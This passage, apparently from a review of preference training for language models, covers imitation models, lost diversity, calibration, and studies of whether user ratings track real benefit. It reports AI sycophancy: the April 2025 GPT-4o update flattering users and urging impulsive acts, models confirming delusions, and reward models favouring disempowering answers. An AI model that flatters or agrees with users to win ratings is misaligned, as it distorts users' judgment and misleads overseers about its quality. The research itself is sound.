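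The choice of prompts helped to hide such failures. Gudibande and colleagues removed coding questions from the human comparison because crowdworkers couldn't reliably judge them, and coding was one of the areas where the imitators did not improve. The imitators did follow instructions better than the base models and produced less toxic text, which are real improvements for users. Using a larger base model raised both the ratings and the test scores, but adding more imitation data raised neither by much.

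### Performance on new kinds of prompt

Tests with one right answer don't suit open-ended requests well, so another approach is to keep measuring preference but change the prompts. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) did this with models based on LLaMA 7B in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. (This is not the Kirk who led the PRISM study.) They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and tested them on news articles, as Stiennon and colleagues had. They also tested the AlpacaFarm models on two new sets of instructions, the harder of which consisted of requests with several steps that built on one another.

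The feedback-trained models beat the demonstration-trained ones on every set, familiar or new. That alone doesn't show that they adapt better to new tasks, because they were already ahead on the familiar ones. If one model's win rate against a set of reference answers falls from 60% to 40% and another's falls from 40% to 20%, the first is still better, but both have lost the same amount. The results were mixed when comparing how much the win rates fell. Both kinds of model had about the same drop from Reddit to the news, and about the same drop on the easier new instructions. On the instructions with several steps, the feedback-trained model's win rate fell much less.

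GPT-4 judged the responses, and the researchers had checked that its ratings were a good substitute for human ones. But GPT-4 can share human raters' weaknesses. In the imitation study, its ratings followed the same trends as the crowdworkers', so it gave high ratings to the same confident mistakes. The advantage on multi-step instructions is therefore better evidence about what raters would prefer than about whether the model carried out every step correctly.

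Theory gives some reason to expect a gain to carry over to new prompts of the same kind. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a bound on the gap between performance on the training data and on new data. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the amount of training data, so four times as much data halves it. The proof assumes a simple, linear reward model and training data that covers the relevant features well. Bounds of this type normally apply only to new prompts from the same source, so they offer little reassurance to the law firm.

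Kirk and colleagues' findings are easy to confuse with a broader debate over whether reinforcement learning teaches transferable skills while demonstrations teach only memorization. That debate is largely about tasks where success can be measured directly, without raters. Even on those tasks, the contrast is weaker than it first appeared. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025), models trained on demonstrations with varied prompts matched or beat reinforcement learning on decision-making tasks. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that training on demonstrations carries over to new problems when the data covers the methods needed to solve them. Neither result measures the effect of preference ratings, but both suggest that comparing reinforcement learning with training on a narrow set of demonstrations can make reinforcement learning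 look better than it is.

### Less varied answers

A rater who compares two answers to one prompt can't see what the model would write if someone asked again. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, asked a model trained with direct preference optimisation for a two-sentence story about a doctor and a close relative. In both stories they print, the doctor is named Amelia and is caring for her elderly father. Either story might win a comparison, but a writer looking for ideas would prefer a model whose stories vary more.

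Kirk and colleagues measured this loss of variety by having models write 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The feedback-trained model's summaries were much more alike in wording and meaning than the demonstration-trained model's. There was no real difference on a third measure, how often the summaries contradicted one another. The researchers also found no meaningful difference in early tests on general instructions, but their measures were designed for short texts and may not work well on long answers.

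Slocum and colleagues trace the loss to the same arithmetic that can amplify sycophancy. Suppose a model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and a share p of raters prefer the first. After ideal training with a penalty of strength β, the probability of the first answer is

p^(1/β) / [p^(1/β) + (1 − p)^(1/β)]

If 80% of raters prefer the first answer and β is 0.1, the trained model gives it 99.9999% of the time. It almost never gives the answer the other 20% preferred, even if the question was a matter of taste.

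This can also make a model worse at hard problems. Suppose a geometry problem has two possible approaches, and raters favor the first 60% of the time but only the second works. With β at 0.1, the trained model tries the second approach in under 2% of its attempts. It has about a 24% chance of trying it at least once in 16 attempts, whereas the original model, which chose evenly between the two, would almost certainly have done so.

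Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. The formula implies that a stronger penalty should preserve more variety, but when Kirk and colleagues strengthened the penalty, variety fell further and so did performance.

Slocum and colleagues tested the idea on school mathematics with models based on Mistral 7B, comparing standard preference training with their own version, which rewards variety. Standard training did best on easy and medium problems. The more varied model did better on the hardest problems, where a model had up to 128 attempts and needed only one correct answer. On one of the two datasets, it matched the standard model's 128-attempt result in 84 attempts. An AI supplied the preferences. The experiment compared two kinds of preference training, so it doesn't show how either compares with training on demonstrations alone.

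Bai and colleagues' programming results are a partial counterexample. Their largest feedback-trained model solved more problems than the original code model even when each had 100 attempts. They had first chosen the best randomness setting for each model, which can restore some of the lost variety. Slocum and colleagues also found that more randomness helped on hard problems, though less than their own method did, and too much turned the text into nonsense. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes another method that produced more varied answers than standard RLHF, and GPT-4 also scored those answers higher. Some of the loss of variety therefore comes from the usual training method and would not necessarily follow from every use of preference ratings.

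### Confidence that doesn't match accuracy

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are correct. To measure this, researchers sort answers into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

calibration error = Σ (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

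If a model answers half its questions with 95% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and answers the other half with 60% confidence and gets 60% right, its calibration error is 0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0, or 10 percentage points.

Slocum and colleagues measured confidence by the probabilities their models gave to the options in multiple-choice questions. Standard preference training made calibration significantly worse than it was after training on demonstrations. Their more varied models were better calibrated than the demonstration-trained model and about as accurate as those with standard preference training. Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and the effect may be larger or smaller in today's assistants, which are also trained on automatically checked answers.

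A model may still have some sense of what it knows even when these probabilities are poorly calibrated. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), researchers asked feedback-trained models to state their confidence, and GPT-4's stated confidence was substantially better calibrated than its internal probabilities. This helps users who think to ask how confident the model is, but it can raise a preference rating only if the rater can tell from a single answer whether the confidence was justified.

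## Whether people are better served by the model they prefer

A high rating might mean that an answer looks good to an onlooker, that it pleases the person who asked, or that it leaves that person better off. For example, if someone asks a chatbot to write a cover letter, a stranger can judge whether it reads well, and the applicant can also judge whether it is true and sounds like them. Neither knows yet whether it will lead to an interview.

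Many of the ratings behind published win rates come from people who didn't write the prompts. InstructGPT's raters, for example, had to guess what OpenAI's customers wanted. Chatbot Arena's visitors judge answers to their own requests, but they vote before using the answers. To find out whether the preferred model is also more useful, researchers have to watch people use it and measure results that don't depend on anyone's opinion of the model.

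### Quizzes, crosswords and summaries

In *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, a team based mainly at Stanford University, recorded 1,015 sessions in which people worked with one of four models from the GPT-3 era. TextDavinci and the much smaller TextBabbage were versions of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to follow instructions. Davinci, the original GPT-3, and Jumbo, from AI21 Labs, were base models. The study can't isolate the effect of preference ratings, because it compares instruction training as a whole with none, but it shows whether people's opinions of a model match what they achieve with it.

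In one task, 342 people took a multiple-choice quiz and could ask a model for help on half the questions. In another, 350 people worked on a crossword for about 30 minutes and could consult a model. Afterwards they rated the model's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

| Model | Quiz answers correct | Helpfulness in the quiz | Crossword letters correct | Helpfulness in the crossword |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDavinci | 69% | 4.60 | 63% | 3.14 |
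| TextBabbage | 52% | 3.84 | 47% | 2.27 |
| Davinci | 48% | 3.52 | 55% | 1.92 |
| Jumbo | 54% | 3.26 | 56% | 2.20 |

TextDavinci came first in every column, so the model people rated highest was also the one they did best with. Ratings and results matched less well for the other models. People found Jumbo the least helpful in the quiz, although they got slightly more answers right with it than with TextBabbage or Davinci. In the crossword, they found TextBabbage more helpful than Davinci but filled in fewer correct letters with it. The differences in accuracy among these three models are small enough to be due to chance.

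The results for individual puzzles are stronger evidence that people can overestimate a model's help. People rated TextDavinci the most helpful model on all five crosswords, but with it they got significantly more letters right on only one and did significantly worse on another. The researchers suspect that people mistook the instruction-trained models' fluent, confident wrong answers for help. TextBabbage, for example, told one player that the United States had won the 2018 World Cup, which France won.

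However, a crossword player may care about enjoying the puzzle as well as getting the letters right. One participant said the task might be less fun if the AI gave away all the answers.

In a third task, users and outside judges favored different models. Thirty-nine users corrected the models' summaries of news articles, and 18 other people judged a sample of the uncorrected summaries. The judges found 89% of TextBabbage's summaries consistent with the article, compared with 65% of TextDavinci's. The users rated TextDavinci more helpful (4.2 against 3.4) and changed its summaries less, by about 12 words on average, compared with 16 for TextBabbage's.

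TextBabbage copied much longer stretches of the articles, which makes a summary easy to check, as in OpenAI's 2019 experiment. The models also saw each user's earlier corrections, and as a session went on, people changed TextDavinci's summaries less and TextBabbage's more. This suggests that TextDavinci was better at learning what a particular user wanted, but people may also have missed some of its mistakes. Outside raters who judged summaries one at a time could not see this trend.

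### Programmers' preferences and their speed

Programming offers a more practical test, because researchers can check whether a program passes its tests and time the work. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 programmers, most of them students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without a model, and the rest used one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

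Programmers without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task. The table shows how much that time changed with three kinds of model, what share of the suggested code programmers accepted as they typed, and how helpful they found the model.

| Model | Change in time per task | Suggestions accepted | Helpfulness out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 78 seconds less | 15% | 5.1 |
| CodeLlama, 34 billion parameters | 64 seconds less | 5% | 3.3 |
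| CodeLlama, 7 billion parameters | 10 seconds more | 9% | 4.2 |

GPT-3.5 saved the most time and was the most popular of the three models. The larger CodeLlama seems to have saved about a minute per task and the smaller one no time, yet programmers preferred the smaller one. Only GPT-3.5's time saving was statistically significant, and the gap between the two CodeLlama models in accepted suggestions could be due to chance. But among people using the chat window, those with the larger CodeLlama finished tasks about 23% faster than those with the smaller one (95% confidence interval 3% to 39%).

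Programmers had understandable reasons to dislike the larger CodeLlama. In comments on its suggestions, 54% of people complained that it missed the context, for example by using the wrong programming language. In the chat window, it took about ten seconds to reply, twice as long as the other two models. People still worked faster with it despite these faults.

Accepting a suggestion is also a hasty rating. Programmers often accept code just to see it properly formatted, then delete it. Mozannar and colleagues therefore checked whether accepted code was still there 15, 30 and 60 seconds later. Code from GPT-3.5 and the larger CodeLlama remained more often than code from the smaller CodeLlama, which matches the time savings better than the acceptance rates do. How often people keep a suggestion may therefore be a better measure of its usefulness than how often they accept it.

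The researchers later added GPT-4o, but did not assign people to it at random. Programmers gave it the highest helpfulness score, 6.9, compared with 6.3 for GPT-3.5 in the chat window, but they did not finish tasks significantly faster with it. None of the models significantly increased the number of tasks people completed. With a model, people seemed to rearrange data and edit existing code faster, but solve algorithm puzzles more slowly.

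Both studies apply only indirectly to win rates, because people rated the model they had worked with rather than choosing between two answers. With so few models, the studies can't establish how closely preference and performance match in general, but they show that the match can be good for the best model and poor for the others. Both measured results within minutes, so they can't show whether a programmer learned anything or whether the code was easy to maintain.

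### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Companies can collect preferences from far more people than researchers can, and from people using a product for their own purposes. In April 2025, OpenAI relied on such preferences when it decided to release an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update days later.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a ChatGPT update that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. Both the old and new versions were trained on human feedback, but the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI considers these votes useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. The update also included changes involving the model's memory of users and more recent data. Each change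 had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI's checks before a release included automatic tests of skills such as mathematics and coding, safety tests, conversations with in-house experts, and a trial with a small number of users. In the trial, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update generally did well on the automatic tests, and the trial users seemed to like it. Some of the experts said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not specifically identify sycophancy. None of the release checks tested for sycophancy.

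OpenAI had to weigh favorable measurements against a few experts' unease. It released the update because of positive signals from trial users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior was unacceptable, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

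In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People may tire of compliments they enjoyed at first, but a vote on one answer records only their first reaction.

Users' own feedback after the release helped reveal the problem, so the episode suggests that a short trial can miss what people notice after a few days. It doesn't show that people can't recognize a sycophantic model. OpenAI published no figures from the trial and no estimate of how many people the update harmed, so we can't tell how strong the preference was or how much harm it concealed.

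After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release checks. It also committed to blocking a release over a model's behavior even if user trials looked good. It planned to let volunteers try some models before release. In its first explanation, it had promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback.

### Advice that takes the user's side

Experiments can also test how flattering advice affects the people who receive it. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked 804 people to imagine themselves in a dispute from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Participants then read an AI reply that either sided with the poster or agreed with the readers.

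In a second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with GPT-4o for eight rounds. Hidden instructions told the model to treat the person's actions either as justified or as unjustified. The version of the study Cheng and colleagues (2026) published in *Science* added 801 people who read replies to the imagined disputes. Some of these people believed a human had written the replies.

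The table compares people who got a supportive reply with people who got a critical one. Willingness to make amends combines apologizing, trying to improve the situation, and changing one's behavior.

| | Imagined dispute | Imagined dispute, human or AI adviser | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to make amends | −28% | −21% | −10% |
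| Rating of the reply's quality | +9% | +15% | +9% |

People gave higher ratings to the advice that made them less willing to make amends. In the first and last experiments, they were also about 13% more likely to say they would use the model again for similar questions. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 50% of participants who had received a supportive reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received a critical one.

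Participants did not seem to notice the flattery. They described the supportive model as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. When they believed that a human had written the reply, they trusted it more and rated it higher, but it influenced their judgment no more than when they knew it came from an AI.

The experiments had no neutral adviser, so we can't tell how much supportive replies raised people's confidence and how much critical replies lowered it. The researchers found that people often took neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference in ratings may also reflect dislike of a model that kept finding fault.

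Whether the supportive replies left people worse off is less clear. In the second experiment, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts and nobody established who was to blame, so some participants may have been right not to apologize. Reddit readers had reached a verdict on the imagined disputes, but those participants had no real relationship to repair. All the experiments measured what people said or wrote immediately afterwards, and none tracked what they did later. They are good evidence that people rate agreeable advice more highly, but weaker evidence that it causes lasting harm.

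### Ratings of risky conversations

The largest study of this question in real conversations is *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Anthropic and two other institutions. They used software to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, by whether they might lead people to believe something false, adopt moral judgments that were not really theirs, or act against their own values. The researchers call this "disempowerment potential".

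Even the most common problem, a risk of false beliefs, was severe in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. Some users asked for word-for-word romantic messages across 50 to 100 exchanges, and the model supplied the wording, the emojis and how many hours to wait before sending. The model also confirmed other users' beliefs that they were prophets or that organized groups were following them.

The researchers also classified over 500,000 other conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms received a thumbs-up more often than average.

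The pattern changed when the text suggested that harm had already happened. People who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more favorable ratings than average, and most of them still held the belief. Ratings were much less favorable from people who appeared to have acted against their values or accepted a judgment that was not their own. Those who had acted against their values often expressed regret (one said, "it wasn't me"), for example because a message the AI had drafted damaged a relationship.

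A person can therefore give a high rating because they have not discovered the harm. But the method partly explains the contrast between the groups. The software used expressions of regret to identify many of the people who had acted against their values, and people who regret taking advice are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up.

The higher ratings may also reflect good help. Someone who asks for help with a painful message to a relative may get it, even if the conversation also carries a risk. Sharma and colleagues could not know how the same person would have rated a different answer, and the votes applied to whole conversations. People who vote may also differ from those who don't. The study shows that users' ratings are not a reliable sign of these risks, but it does not show that users prefer to be harmed.

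If users' ratings don't reflect the risk, the scores of a reward model trained on human preferences may not either. The researchers had a Claude model write 3,600 prompts that might lead a chatbot to take over a user's judgment, selected the 360 most likely to do so, and generated 32 answers to each. An Anthropic reward model trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave higher scores to answers with more disempowerment potential. Because the researchers chose prompts likely to elicit such answers, the test can't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

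### What the person asking knows

These studies don't show that outsiders are generally better judges than users. Users know why they asked, what they have already tried and what they can tolerate. After an argument, someone may want sympathy while knowing that it doesn't mean they were right. Sharma and colleagues accept much of this. They define disempowerment by a person's own values and don't treat following someone else's advice as harmful in itself.

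Objective measures of results also depend on what someone chose to measure. The crossword study counted correct letters, and the programming study measured time in seconds. A player who wanted a challenge or a student who wanted to understand the code might have been better served by a model that scored worse on these measures.

Users can also notice faults that standard tests miss. In *Putting HUMANS first*, Gan, Held and Yang (2026) collected 776 ratings from people who had each talked to one of seven voice assistants for ten minutes. The assistants' average scores on 40 automatic tasks correlated at 0.85 with these ratings, but people complained about long-winded answers and robotic speech, which the tasks did not emphasize. Long answers are a burden for listeners, who can't skim them.

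A correlation based on only seven assistants is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.27 to 0.98 by the usual formula. Gan and colleagues also treat users' satisfaction as the standard that other measures should match, so their study can't show whether the assistants people liked most served them best.

### Judging finished work

Researchers can make ratings reflect usefulness more closely by changing who judges and what they judge. GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 evaluation, uses tasks based on real work in 44 occupations. Experienced professionals compare finished work by AI models with work by people in their own occupation, without knowing which is which.

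Having professionals judge work in their own field addresses some weaknesses of ordinary preference ratings. An accountant can open a spreadsheet, check the formulas and recognize an error that would lead a client to send the work back. Professionals also judge something a client might use, such as a complete report, and not just one reply in a chat.

The professional, however, still judges the work without having to rely on it. A contract may impress another lawyer and fail two years later in a dispute that neither lawyer foresaw. Blind comparison also doesn't remove the appeal of a neat layout, although an expert is less likely to be swayed by it. Because GDPval compares models with people, it doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. To do that, researchers would need to give the same tasks to one model before and after that training.

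According to Sharma and colleagues, human feedback still has a central role in training, but developers often also use artificial training data based on written descriptions of how a model should behave. These descriptions can require a model to correct a user's mistake even when users would rate agreement more highly. OpenAI's guidelines already discouraged sycophancy when it released the April 2025 update, so companies also need to test whether their models follow the written rules.

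Another option is to ask the same person to rate an answer twice, once on receiving it and again after using it. The applicant could rate the cover letter again after hearing from the employer, and a programmer could report whether the suggested code was still in the project a month later. A drop in the rating would reveal answers that looked better than they were. This method would miss people who never discover the mistake, like the Claude users who still believed something false when they gave the conversation a thumbs-up. Someone has to check the answer itself to find those cases.
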